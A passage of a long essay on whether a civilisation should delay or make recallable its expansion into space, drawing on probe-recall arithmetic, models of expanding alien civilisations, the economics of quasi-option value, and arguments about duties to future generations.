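Probes can wait for permission to settle without delaying settlement, because a message travels faster than a probe. If a probe leaves for Andromeda at 99 per cent of light speed, permission sent up to 25,000 years later will still get there first. For a galaxy 10 billion light-years away, the margin at the same average speed is about 100 million years. A civilisation could therefore launch its probes before deciding what to do with distant galaxies, and would lose no time as long as it decided soon enough for its message to overtake them.

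The probes in MacAskill's essay for Forethought also build a receiver, but only as part of an industrial base. They would already have used some of the local material by the time an instruction to leave everything alone arrived. Building the receiver first and the industry only after a reply would be a small change to the design.

Any such design has to specify what a probe does if it receives no signal. If the probe stops, a disaster at home that ended the signals would halt every probe permanently. Armstrong and Sandberg mention protection against disasters and wars as one reason to spread out, and someone with that motive would want the probes to continue without a signal. But then the probes would also continue if the order to stop got lost.

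Another option is to launch in stages, with the first probes going only part of the way and checking with home before anyone goes farther. Olson's budget can be used to estimate roughly how much this would reduce the volume that the expansion can finally reach. Sending a question home from 100 million light-years away and waiting for the answer uses up 200 million light-years of the budget, which reduces that volume by about 4 per cent. If the stopping point were a billion light-years away, the loss would be about a third, though the probes would have more to report by then.

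These restrictions work only as long as the copies keep them. Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter plan launches about 165 billion probes. For the expected number of failures to be below one, each probe's chance of losing its restriction would have to be less than one in 165 billion, not counting the copies made after landing. A replicator that lost the restriction would multiply while the others waited, and its descendants would inherit the defect. In an earlier paper, the economist Robin Hanson argued that settlers who move in short hops would evolve towards rapid expansion for a similar reason. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that direct launches leave at most two steps between home and any colony, so there is little opportunity for evolution. Launching in stages would provide more chances to stop, but also more generations in which copies could lose a restriction.

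Olson points out that an expansion can keep going even if the settlers' goals drift, provided that those in each galaxy have some reason of their own to settle the next. A civilisation with a single, unchanging goal might be easier to stop. Olson takes up the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet and gathers distant resources to protect it. It would have no reason to found colonies that could never send a signal home, because they could not help protect the planet.

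Some settlers might remove the restriction on purpose. Armstrong and Sandberg expect that criminal or oppressed groups might want to escape from a dominant power, and such groups would ignore an order to stop. A spacecraft sent after them at the same speed would never catch up. If the fugitives travelled at 98 per cent of light speed with a century's head start, a pursuer at 99 per cent would catch them 9,900 years after their launch. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a power determined to prevent this would send its own guardian probes everywhere first. The designers of an expansion therefore only partly control whether it can be recalled, because that also depends on who else can launch.

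### If other civilisations are expanding

An expansion from Earth might stop without anyone ordering it to, because it met another civilisation's expansion. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model civilisations they call "grabby", which all expand at the same speed, visibly change the space they control and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. Each stops expanding in a given direction only when it meets another.

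The model is meant to explain why humans have appeared so early in the history of the universe. If life has to pass through n very unlikely steps to reach our level, the chance that it has done so by a given time grows as the n-th power of that time. With six steps, the middle estimate of Hanson and colleagues, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Some stars will last for trillions of years, so unless their planets are unsuitable, nearly all advanced life should arise long after us. Hanson and colleagues suggest that there is a deadline because grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, and any species that finds itself in empty space must have appeared before they arrive.

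Slowly expanding civilisations would show up as large altered regions in the sky. Nobody has seen any, so Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, which leaves little time between when others could first see them and when they arrive. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. They also estimate that humans or their descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

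All of this is inferred from a few facts about Earth's history and an apparently empty sky. The puzzle largely disappears if planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life. The estimate of speed also assumes that expansion is easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) challenges this assumption, arguing that machines might spread with little visible effect, which would make an empty-looking sky weaker evidence than the model assumes. Armstrong and Sandberg had already argued that taking over the cosmos discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. Hanson and colleagues allow for this possibility, and say that the expansion may then be slower and that astronomers should look for faint borders in the sky.

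If the model is right, the cosmic horizon matters much less for recall, because neighbours would halt the expansion long before its colonies lost contact. At Ord's density of galaxies, a sphere holding between 100,000 and 30 million of them would have a radius of about 0.3 to 2 billion light-years. By Olson's formula, even a colony at the edge could exchange about 7 to 50 messages with home.

Galaxies left empty by a recall might not stay empty. MacAskill puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50 per cent if life from Earth never did. Recalling the probes for good might therefore only change who uses those galaxies, and once another civilisation had settled there, its defences could make the recall strategically irreversible.

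A civilisation that halted temporarily would lose much less. If two civilisations expand towards each other at nearly the speed of light, each year that one of them stands still moves their eventual border about half a light-year closer to its home. If it paused for a million years, it would lose half a million light-years out of a radius of at least 300 million.

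## When is it better to wait before an irreversible step?

A civilisation that delays its expansion has more time to learn what to do with the galaxies it can reach, but it can reach fewer of them. Economists began to analyse such choices in the 1970s, using the example of wild land that a developer could permanently spoil. They found that waiting can be worth more than it first appears if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and doesn't sacrifice too much by waiting.

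### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop a piece of land if development is permanent and its future benefits are uncertain. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Both found that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for delay. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This is what "option value" has meant in the preceding sections. Economists added "quasi" because "option value" already referred to an idea that, unlike this one, depends on dislike of risk.

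Suppose a government can dam a valley now or in ten years, and that nobody can ever remove the dam. Building now would produce electricity worth 10 in the first decade. After that, there is a 60 per cent chance that the dam will bring a further net gain of 50, and a 40 per cent chance that it will do net damage of 40, because the valley turns out to contain something precious. The later effects are worth 30 − 16 = 14 on average, so building now is worth 10 + 14 = 24.

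If the government waits and learns nothing, it will still build the dam ten years later, but the expected value will be only 14 because it will have lost the first decade's electricity. But if research settles the question in the meantime, the government will build only if the results are favorable. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 50 = 30, more than the 24 from building now. The quasi-option value is 16, the difference between waiting with research and waiting without it.

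*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) gives a general version of this calculation. If the immediate benefit is B, the later gain G, the later loss L and the chance of the gain p, then building now is worth B + pG − (1 − p)L. Waiting and learning is worth pG, because the government avoids the loss. Building now is therefore better only if B is greater than (1 − p)L. The size of G doesn't affect the choice, because the government can have the gain either way. In this model, the only reason to hurry is the immediate benefit lost by waiting.

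Quasi-option value can't be negative, but the immediate benefit can still outweigh it. If the first decade's electricity were worth 20 instead of 10, building now would be worth 34, and the government should go ahead even if the decision is permanent. Arrow and Fisher said explicitly that irreversibility alone is no reason to refuse a project. Fisher and Hanemann add that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit to add to the total. An analyst who has worked out what the government would do after each possible piece of news has already counted it.

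Many analysts replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and choose the option with the best average. Fisher (1997) admits in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that he has done this himself. This shortcut gives the maximum of the expected values (max E), whereas someone who can choose after learning more gets the expected value of the maximum (E max). E max is never smaller than max E, and the difference between them is the quasi-option value.

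Fisher also shows that the formula matches one that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use for business investment. In their theory, a firm that could build a factory holds something like a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. If it builds today, it gives up the chance to see how prices move first. Fisher points out that neither the freedom to postpone nor the prospect of learning more has value without the other.

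### When waiting does not help

As in the dam example, people might learn nothing by waiting to expand into space. Astronomers might well find out within a century whether other civilisations are nearby, but it is much less clear that philosophers would work out what to do with a galaxy in that time. Even if they did, the people in power might ignore the answer.

Sometimes people can find out whether more development would be worthwhile only by doing some. An oil company, for example, has to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is oil off the coast of California. In such cases, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for starting, a point Fisher and Hanemann credit to A. Myrick Freeman, among others. Fisher and Hanemann think it is more usual to be able to learn without developing anything, as when biologists study a forest's plants for possible medicines without felling the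 forest.

Some questions about expanding into space can be studied while waiting, but others can be answered only by acting. Researchers can study whether a digital mind can suffer without anyone settling another galaxy. Designers could learn how reliably a probe copies itself only by building some, though they could do that near home. But some facts about societies spread over thousands of light-years might become clear only once such societies existed.

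The choice also depends on how much the company must do to learn what it needs to know. If it can learn everything from a single exploratory well, the best plan may be to drill that well and then stop to think. A larger start may be justified if information comes in gradually as development proceeds. For an expansion, the equivalent of one well would be a settlement around one star. That would be a reasonable experiment only if its builders could stop it from spreading, because a self-copying machine that lost its restrictions would start the wider expansion.

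Waiting can also be irreversible. The OECD notes that both the benefits and the costs of a policy may be impossible to recover, and gives the example of a fishing fleet, which is hard to convert to other uses. People who die during a delay can't be brought back, and a rival who takes a star system in the meantime may never give it up. If acting and waiting both close off possibilities, the irreversibility of one isn't enough to decide between them, and we have to compare what would be lost in each case.

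### Larger first steps

Arrow, Fisher and Henry established their result for choices that are all or nothing, or whose benefits rise in proportion to the amount of development. Economists have disagreed about what happens when people can choose how much to develop and the benefits are not proportional to that amount.

In 1980, Larry Epstein gave the best-known condition for when the prospect of better information justifies a smaller first step. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains and criticises it. The condition uses J(x, π), the best expected result from later choices after a first step of size x, where π is the set of probabilities the decision-maker will by then assign to the possible states of the world. The slope of J with respect to x is the later benefit of making the first step slightly larger. Better information makes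 π vary more, since good and bad news push the probabilities in opposite directions. If the slope is concave in π, this extra variation lowers its average, so the first step should be smaller. If the slope is convex, the average rises and the first step should be larger.

One of Epstein's examples is a firm that chooses the size of its factory now and the number of its workers later, once it knows the price of its product. Knowing that it will learn the price may lead the firm to build a bigger factory, to take full advantage of a high price. This is more likely if extra workers are a poor substitute for extra machines. Epstein concluded that the case for small first steps fails whenever the early choice directly affects later benefits.

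Narain and colleagues think this goes too far. They argue that Epstein's condition is sufficient for the effect but not necessary. They also propose measuring the effect by how close a choice comes to the point of greatest flexibility, which isn't always the smallest possible step. They argue that the effect, defined this way, also holds for Epstein's firm, and they consider the remaining exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also defends the effect but finds that it fails for people who are very reluctant to accept less at one time in return for more at another.

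In an expansion, some early steps may leave more options open than doing nothing would. Better telescopes and a large archive would give later people more to choose from, and so might probes that land, build only a receiver and wait for instructions. Sending such probes would be a large first engineering step, but it would leave most of the decision open and reduce what is lost by taking a long time to make it.

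### The price of delay

Bostrom (2003) calculates in *Astronomical Waste* how many lives a delay might prevent. He considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumes it contains about 10^13 stars. Machinery around each star could perform perhaps 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer. The supercluster could therefore support about 10^38 simulated human lives at a time. If each life lasts a century, each century of delay prevents about 10^38 potential lives, or about 10^29 per second.

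Readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person can use his lower estimate. With 10 billion biological humans around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for each second of delay. These figures seem to make speed more important than almost anything else, at least for someone who adds up the value of all lives and counts future ones equally.

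Bostrom rejects that conclusion. Any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades, while galaxies last for billions of years. A catastrophe that prevented the expansion would lose all of its value. He estimates that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million is 1 per cent of a billion. A utilitarian of this kind should therefore put safety well ahead of speed. According to a reference entry also called *Astronomical waste*, later writers who use his title usually mean the cost of a failed or flawed expansion rather than the cost of delay, which was his main subject.

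The answer is different if only people who already exist, or will exist anyway, matter morally. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each living person, which is terrible but comparable to other great harms. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that some people now alive could survive to enjoy the resources of space, perhaps for billions of subjective years, speed matters a great deal to them, because they might die of old age during a delay. Bostrom thinks someone with this view would have to balance the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying before the benefits arrive.

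He also counts every second of delay as a permanent loss. Sunlight that nobody collects is lost for good, but a civilisation could still use the matter in the stars later. A star like the Sun turns so little of its mass into light each year that a civilisation able to convert any matter into energy would lose less than one part in 10 trillion of the star's usable energy by waiting a year. If it could use only fusion, it would lose around one part in 100 billion.

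Cosmic expansion causes a larger loss than that. Ord calculates that it puts about three more galaxies out of reach each year, which shrinks the reachable volume by about one part in 5 billion. The total loss is about 0.02 per cent after a million years, 1 per cent after 50 million and 20 per cent after a billion. These percentages are much the same for spacecraft travelling at 2 per cent of light speed or faster. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 or so galaxies of the Local Group would still be within reach, out of some 20 billion now.

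In *The Precipice*, Ord warns against drawing "a grand strategy of haste" from the absolute amount lost by waiting, since the proportion matters instead. In a later paper, he points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion. The gain would be about three times the loss, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of the speed. An equally small improvement in the civilisation's chance of surviving until the launch, or in what it did with each galaxy, would also justify the year.

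The same arithmetic can count against waiting. If a civilisation has a one-in-a-million chance each year of being destroyed before it launches, its expected loss from that risk is 5,000 times its loss from galaxies receding out of reach. Bostrom's maxim to minimise existential risk therefore doesn't always favour delay. Waiting helps if people use the time to make the launch safer or wiser, but it adds to the risk if they learn little while exposed to the same dangers. Ord notes that settlements on many planets and around many stars would make a civilisation harder to destroy, which is a safety argument for launching sooner.

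Delay would mean losing more territory if there were expanding neighbours, like those in the model of Hanson and colleagues. With a territory 300 million light-years in radius, the smallest estimated from that model, a million-year pause would reduce the volume by about 0.5 per cent instead of 0.02 per cent. A thousand-year pause would still reduce it by only about one part in 200,000.

### How much could a mistake lose?

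If almost any expansion would be wonderful, there is little to learn that would justify waiting. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues, however, that most of the ways a civilisation could survive and prosper would fall far short of the best it could do. It defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a "mostly-great" future as one with at least half that value. A future has less than half the value of the best feasible one if an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction would be better than the lesser future for certain.

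That claim is demanding, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that it isn't intuitive. They ask readers to imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live freely and happily, without war and with very little suffering among animals or machines. Most people would be delighted with it, but it could still contain a serious moral error that its inhabitants never noticed, just as people in many past societies failed to see that slavery was wrong.

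No plan for using the matter in space is safe on all reasonable moral views. Future people might fill the galaxies with machines that feel continuous bliss, and lose nearly everything of value if knowledge and friendship also matter. If only the quality of experience matters, they might instead support rich, varied lives with resources that could have produced far more good experience. They might treat digital minds as property. They might settle everywhere when most of the cosmos should have been a nature reserve, or leave it as a reserve when it should have been full of life.

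Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be more like a product than a sum. In their simplest model, five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each get a random score between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is the five scores multiplied together. The average future scores about 0.03, and only one in a thousand scores 0.48 or more. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, which is about 7 per cent of 0.48. Scores of 0.9 on all five factors would give 0.59, but four perfect scores and one of 0.1 would give only 0.1.

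Much of the model's result follows from its assumption that the factors multiply. If they were added instead, a future with one bad score and four perfect ones would get 82 per cent of the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore also consider the main ways a moral view could assign value to resources. If value grows in proportion to the resources used well, a civilisation confined to the Milky Way could get at most about one 20-billionth of what is available. It would also have to use nearly all of its resources in nearly the best way, since Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of matter to be far better than most others.

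Even if value has a ceiling, a modest civilisation may fall far short of it. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, ours can affect only a small part of the total, and within that part value still grows roughly in proportion to the good we add. If the ceiling applies only to the difference our civilisation makes, and good and bad things count separately, a civilisation could reach the ceiling for good things across all its galaxies and still lose more than half of the achievable value because of one star system's worth of misery.

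They do find one kind of view that is easy to satisfy, which subtracts the bad from the good before applying a low ceiling to the result. But they think it has strange implications. If a million galaxies of good exactly balanced a million galaxies of bad, adding one happy solar system would raise the whole from no better than extinction to mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are also unsure how to act without knowing which view is right. They compare a cautious policy with an ambitious one. The cautious policy has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of the best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious policy has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst future. With their illustrative values, the ambitious policy scores 0.6 and the cautious one 0.05 on a view that sets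 no ceiling on value. On a view that limits value in both directions, the ambitious policy still scores 0.6, but the cautious one scores 0.77. Different methods of combining such views give opposite recommendations, so finding out which view is right could be very valuable.

A future with only a small fraction of the best feasible value need not be bleak. According to a comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, our own world with all its pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Waiting would help people hit a narrow target only if they were able to find it and willing to aim at it.

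Someone who values intelligence for its own sake, as Kurzweil sometimes seems to, would worry less about making an irreversible mistake. If almost any thinking computer is good, a galaxy full of the wrong kind of thoughts is still nearly as good as the best one. Such a person should still care about design, since a computer that did twice as much thinking per joule would be twice as valuable, and the gain from better machines could easily outweigh the loss from a short delay. But they would have little reason to wait for progress in moral philosophy.

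### A worked decision

In a made-up example, expanding now has a 60 per cent chance of producing a future worth 100 and a 40 per cent chance of producing one worth 10, so its expected value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64. If the civilisation waits, it has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a plan that is certain to produce a future worth 100. If it discovers nothing, it can still expand with the original odds. Waiting is therefore worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 64 = 67.6.

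The gain of 3.6 disappears if the delay destroys about 5.3 per cent of the value. By Ord's figures, it would take about 270 million years to lose that much to receding galaxies. Even with expanding neighbours and a territory of 300 million light-years in radius, it would take about 11 million years. Over any period that human institutions have dealt with, the loss of galaxies is too small to affect the decision.

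Suppose that no galaxies are lost, but that a rival may launch first and produce a future worth only 10. If the chance of this during the wait is q, waiting is worth 67.6 − 57.6q, which falls to 64 when q is 6.25 per cent. Over a thousand-year wait, even a 1 per cent chance of such a rival, well below that threshold, would reduce the value of waiting by more than 40,000 times as much as losing the galaxies that move out of reach in that time.

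The table compares this case with two others. In the "narrow target" case, expanding now has only a 5 per cent chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth 5, which is closer to what Moorhouse and MacAskill expect. In the "intelligence is enough" case, expanding now again has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 100, but is otherwise worth 98. In all three cases, waiting has a 10 per cent chance of revealing the right plan, and the rival's future is worth as much as the civilisation's own bad result.

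| Case | Expanding now | Waiting | Loss of value that cancels the gain | Chance of a rival that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 64 | 67.6 | 5.3% | 6.25% |
| Narrow target | 9.75 | 18.8 | 48% | 66% |
| Intelligence is enough | 99.2 | 99.28 | 0.08% | 6.25% |

If the target is narrow, the civilisation should accept very large risks to learn, because its current plan will probably fail anyway. If intelligence is enough, waiting gains almost nothing, but the galaxies recede so slowly that it would take a delay of about 4 million years to cancel even that small gain. Extinction is a much more serious worry, because a one in 1,200 chance that everyone died during the wait would also cancel it.

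If the rival's result is as good as the civilisation's own bad one, the rival threshold depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same in the first and last rows. Someone who thinks any intelligence will do loses very little if a rival wins, but has equally little to gain by waiting.

A civilisation that waited and learned nothing would face the same choice again. If, with the original numbers, each period of waiting carries a 1 per cent chance of losing to a rival and a 10 per cent chance of success if no rival appears, then waiting until it either succeeds or loses has an expected value of about 91.7, compared with 67.6 for waiting once with no risk. This assumes that the chance of success stays at 10 per cent after repeated failures. Those failures would be evidence that the chance was lower, and if it fell below about 1.5 per cent, launching would be better than waiting at the same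 1 per cent risk.

The chance that a rival launches first also depends on what the rival expects. Suppose two powers can both launch, and each values its own expansion as in the original example but the other's at only 10. If both launch now with an even chance of winning, each can expect 37. If both wait and then compete on equal terms, each can expect 38.8, so both would prefer that neither launch now. But if only one waits, the other can launch and take everything, which gives the launcher an expected 64 and the one that waited 10. Unless they can hold each other to an agreement, both have a reason to launch at once. If they valued each other's success as much as their own, both would wait.

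## What choices would be left to future generations, and could they use them?

The first power to launch would be choosing for people not yet born. Many lawyers and philosophers think each generation owes its successors a range of options as well as a decent standard of living. They developed this idea for forests, fuels and the climate, and it is harder to apply to galaxies.

### A duty to leave options

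In *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law*, the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss (2008) sets out three principles. Each generation should conserve the diversity of natural and cultural resources (options), pass on the planet in no worse condition than it received it (quality), and give everyone fair access to the inheritance (access). To defend these principles, she borrows from the philosopher John Rawls and imagines a generation that doesn't know when in history it will live. Such a generation would want to receive the planet in at least as good a condition as every other generation.

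The principle of options is needed because nobody can predict what later people will value. They may also find uses for things we think are worthless. *Valuing the Environment* reports the example of natural gas that contains helium, which people might use up before discovering its best use.

Suppose a civilisation has turned every planet it can reach into computers running happy lives of a kind the builders chose. This might satisfy the principle of quality, since the inhabitants could be healthier and happier than anyone alive today and might all have equal access to the machines. But it would breach the principle of options, because anyone who came to value wild planets, or a kind of life the builders hadn't thought of, would have no spare matter to create them.

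How serious the breach is depends on what the builders have fixed. A general-purpose computer can run almost any program, so if later people could choose the programs, they would still have many ways to live. They would have far fewer if the builders had also fixed the programs, or had given a few owners permanent control of the machines.

Brown Weiss was writing about the Earth, and her principle is ambiguous when applied to space. It could mean that later people need only as many options as we have had, in which case we could take every galaxy, since no generation so far has been able to do anything with another one. It could also mean that they must have all the options they would have had without us, which would leave us almost nothing to take. She would probably reject both readings, since she wants to balance the needs of different generations and doesn't ask the present one to sacrifice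 unreasonably for needs that nobody can specify. According to the summary in the National Academies' *Sustaining Our Water Resources* (1993), a generation must not "unduly restrict" later options, which permits some restriction.

If civilisation lasts a million years and a generation takes 25 years, there will be 40,000 generations. Her imagined generation, which doesn't know its place among them, would be unlikely to accept a rule that let a single generation allocate everything.

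In *Sustainability and intergenerational justice*, the British political philosopher Brian Barry (1997) argues from equality that, because people aren't responsible for when they are born, it is unjust to leave later generations a planet with fewer opportunities than we have. A teaching outline of the essay, *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, lists what this requires. Later generations must be able to meet vital needs such as food, clean water, health care and education. The world must also sustain many different ideas of a good life, including one in which nature isn't wholly subordinate to what consumers want.

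A universe of computers could meet the vital needs but fail the other conditions. For example, someone who wanted to live among things nobody had made for a purpose would have nowhere to do so.

A duty to preserve opportunity for future generations also stays equally strong however far in the future they live. Talbot Page, in *Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity*, contrasts his approach with discounting, in which planners give future losses less weight the later they fall and then add everything up. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a loss in a thousand years gets about 1/21,000 of the weight of the same loss today. Planners who used that rate could close off nearly any option for people that far away in exchange for a small gain now.

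A generation may also inherit plenty of resources but have no authority over them, because its predecessors' laws and contracts still bind it. *Justice Between Generations* (Meijers, 2018), a survey of the field, covers this issue, which is known as generational sovereignty.

### Whom would an irreversible choice wrong?

If we left later people too few options, it would be hard to say which of them we had wronged. The British philosopher Derek Parfit made this puzzle, known as the non-identity problem, famous in the 1980s. Who is born depends on when their parents conceive, since a different month means a different egg and sperm. Any large policy changes whom people meet and when they have children. After enough generations, almost no one alive would have existed under a different policy.

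Suppose a woman is born ten thousand years from now on a station orbiting a distant star. The first settlers built the station by taking apart the only living planet there. She would have loved to see the planet, and she thinks they acted badly. But if they had left it alone, she would never have been born. As long as her life is worth living, it is hard to argue that their choice made her worse off.

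The problem affects some definitions of injustice as well as of harm. John Stuart Mill said that injustice requires "some assignable person who is wronged". Barry notes that this definition would make it impossible to treat future generations unjustly.

Many philosophers reply that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular. If the same number of people will exist either way, the outcome in which they have poorer lives is worse, whoever they are. But settling space would greatly change the number of people. Someone who adds up the value of all lives may conclude that a vast population with few options is better than a small one with many. On that view, some outcomes are still worse than others, but there may be no duty to leave options open.

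A better basis for the duty is that people can have claims on whoever creates them. If a couple have a child in order to sell it into slavery, they wrong the child, even if its life is worth living and they would otherwise have had no child. Similarly, anyone who exists might be entitled to a real say in how she lives, and people who knowingly create someone who will lack that say would violate her claim. Brown Weiss thinks that if we have only obligations to later people, we may act from "noblesse oblige", whereas if they have rights, we must look at their interests from their own perspective. Someone who accepts such rights could say that a generation holds them as a group, whichever individuals it contains.

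This approach explains what is wrong with leaving people too little, but it doesn't show that we wrong them by leaving less than we could have. The woman on the station may therefore have no complaint if she has plenty of other choices.

The non-identity problem would also matter less if people lived much longer. Someone who was thirty when the first probe left and lived another ten thousand years could object on her own behalf.

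### Would survival keep the option to stop?

Some people argue that preventing human extinction is valuable partly because it lets later generations decide what to do about space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, examine this argument from the standpoint of someone who isn't sure whether human settlement of space would do more good than harm. It has four premises:

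1. We don't know whether settling space would be good or bad.
2. If humanity survives, later people will be better able to find out.
3. If they find that it would be bad, they will refrain from it or stop.
4. If humanity dies out, nobody can bring it back to make the choice.

On this argument, survival is worth more than the average value of the good and bad futures, because later people could avoid some of the bad ones. This extra value is the quasi-option value described in the previous section, since survival keeps the choice open.

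Brauner and Grosse-Holz think later people would probably know more and reason better than we do. But a moral decision not to settle space would also require good enough values, the willingness to act against strong economic incentives, and enough coordination to stop any group from starting. Small improvements on every count would achieve nothing if any one still fell short of what was required. If values, judgement, unselfishness and coordination each had an independent 70 per cent chance of being good enough, the chance that all four were good enough would be only 24 per cent.

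Critics add a further objection, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept:

1. The option to stop prevents harm only if the people in control would use it.
2. Most of the expected harm comes from futures in which the people or machines in control are indifferent or malicious.
3. In those futures, they would not use it.

The option therefore prevents little of the expected harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with made-up values for settling space, setting the value of extinction at zero. They assume that indifferent and good agents are equally likely to be in control, and that the correct moral view is equally likely to be mainly about preventing harm or to give weight to both good and harm.

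| Correct moral view | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control | Good agents who can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm matters most | −100 | −10 | 0 |
| Good and harm both count | −5 | 100 | 100 |

The option to stop raises the average value of surviving from −3.75 to −1.25, because good agents use it when the correct view is about preventing harm. If indifferent agents also stopped whenever expansion was bad, the average would be 25. The option therefore provides only 2.5 of a possible gain of 28.75, or about 9 per cent, and does not reduce the loss of 100.

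They also made a model in which the future's value had a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and estimated the option's value at 0.07. If the future's value follows a bell curve centred on zero, a perfect decision-maker who could always avoid the bad half would gain about 0.22. These numbers are also illustrative, but in both cases imperfect heirs lose most of the option's potential value.

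Supporters and critics can agree that later people will know more, but they dispute whether those people would stop settlement if they found it was bad, especially in the worst futures. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that a world whose inhabitants could reflect carefully and agree to stop would be unlikely to have become so terrible. It also quotes Lukas Gloor, who thinks most future suffering would come from events that unexpectedly passed a point of no return and left compassionate people without control. Gloor still thinks the option to stop makes survival quite a bit more important, partly because later people might discover something that changes how they see the risks.

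The critics' case is strong if the main danger is a cruel or indifferent power, but weaker if it is an honest mistake by decent people, like the unnoticed moral errors that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe. People who were wrong about digital minds but willing to listen might well change course, and the option to do so could be very valuable. Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly say that the option is worth more to someone unsure which moral view is right than to someone who doubts that later people will be altruistic at all.

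Future generations might choose badly even after careful deliberation. A commenter on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* points out that people might, after reflection, accept enormous suffering for the sake of greater happiness, or endorse severe punishment. If humanity survives, these outcomes remain possible along with better ones. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, treats extinction and astronomical suffering together partly because measures that reduce one risk may increase the other.

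If humans died out, another species or an alien civilisation might settle space instead, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect its values to overlap less with ours than our descendants' values would. So even someone pessimistic about humanity has a reason to prefer that humans survive, whether or not humans would ever choose to stop expanding into space.

### Does expansion add options or remove them?

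A poor civilisation can't do much with distant galaxies, even if nobody has touched them. Brown Weiss expects poor countries to suffer most from climate change because they are the least able to adapt, and a lack of means limits other choices too. Settling a few star systems would provide energy, knowledge and some protection from local disasters, so later generations could carry out plans that earlier ones lacked the means for.

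Future generations might also be able to help others. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess there is a 20 per cent chance that we would eventually conclude the universe is already full of beings or things that matter morally. In that case, they suppose, a quarter of later people's altruistic resources would go towards reducing existing harm. They also suppose that later people would devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic aims as to directly opposed ones. On these figures, an expansion would prevent up to twice as much harm as it deliberately caused. They call the numbers wild guesses and leave out unintended harm, but a civilisation that did not expand could not give this help.

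Wealthy societies can also replace much of what they use up. The economist Julian Simon once bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich $1,000 that the combined price of five metals would fall over ten years, and won. According to Resources' *The Limits to Ingenuity*, scarcity raises the price of most market goods, which encourages buyers to find substitutes and producers to find new supplies. Much of what a civilisation would take from space is replaceable, because iron from one asteroid is as good as iron from another. But the fossils of an unvisited planet have no market price that would rise as they ran out, and no invention could replace them.

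The first few settlements would take few options away from later people. If a civilisation has settled one star in a galaxy of a hundred billion, settling another adds a second society and leaves nearly everything else untouched. But settling the last wild star system would remove the chance to keep one wild. An expansion could therefore add options for a long time and then start to remove them, and self-copying probes might pass that point before anyone had decided where it was.

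More societies would also mean more experiments in how to live, but not necessarily more choice for any one person. If a thousand societies each allowed only one way of life and nobody could move between them, each person would still have only one option. Settlers who could receive messages but not travel would at least learn about the alternatives, while those beyond contact would have to think of them for themselves.

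Independence also makes some joint decisions nearly impossible. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni warns that if people settle space before they have deliberated enough together, the distances between them could severely limit their ability to cooperate in preventing suffering on a cosmic scale. Suppose that preventing some disaster requires every society to refrain from some action, and that each has an independent 99 per cent chance of doing so. A hundred societies would have a 37 per cent chance of success, but a thousand would have only about one chance in 23,000.

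The Sentience Institute recommends that humanity make sure the future it would build is worth living in before it colonises the universe. This order has some support because a united civilisation can still split into many independent ones later, but after the split they may never be able to act together again.

### Three heirs

People in different places and periods would inherit different choices. The table compares someone born on Earth fifty years after the first launch, one of the first settlers of a distant star system, and someone created after all reachable matter has an owner.

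| Heir | What she can still decide | What others have decided for her | What she needs in order to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on Earth | What happens to the Earth, whether to launch more probes, and what to tell those in flight | That probes are on their way, and probably what happens to the nearest stars | Political power at home and probes that obey |
| First settler | Which local planets to leave wild, what to build and whom to create | Where she lives, her equipment and perhaps her upbringing | Machines that follow her orders rather than the founders' |
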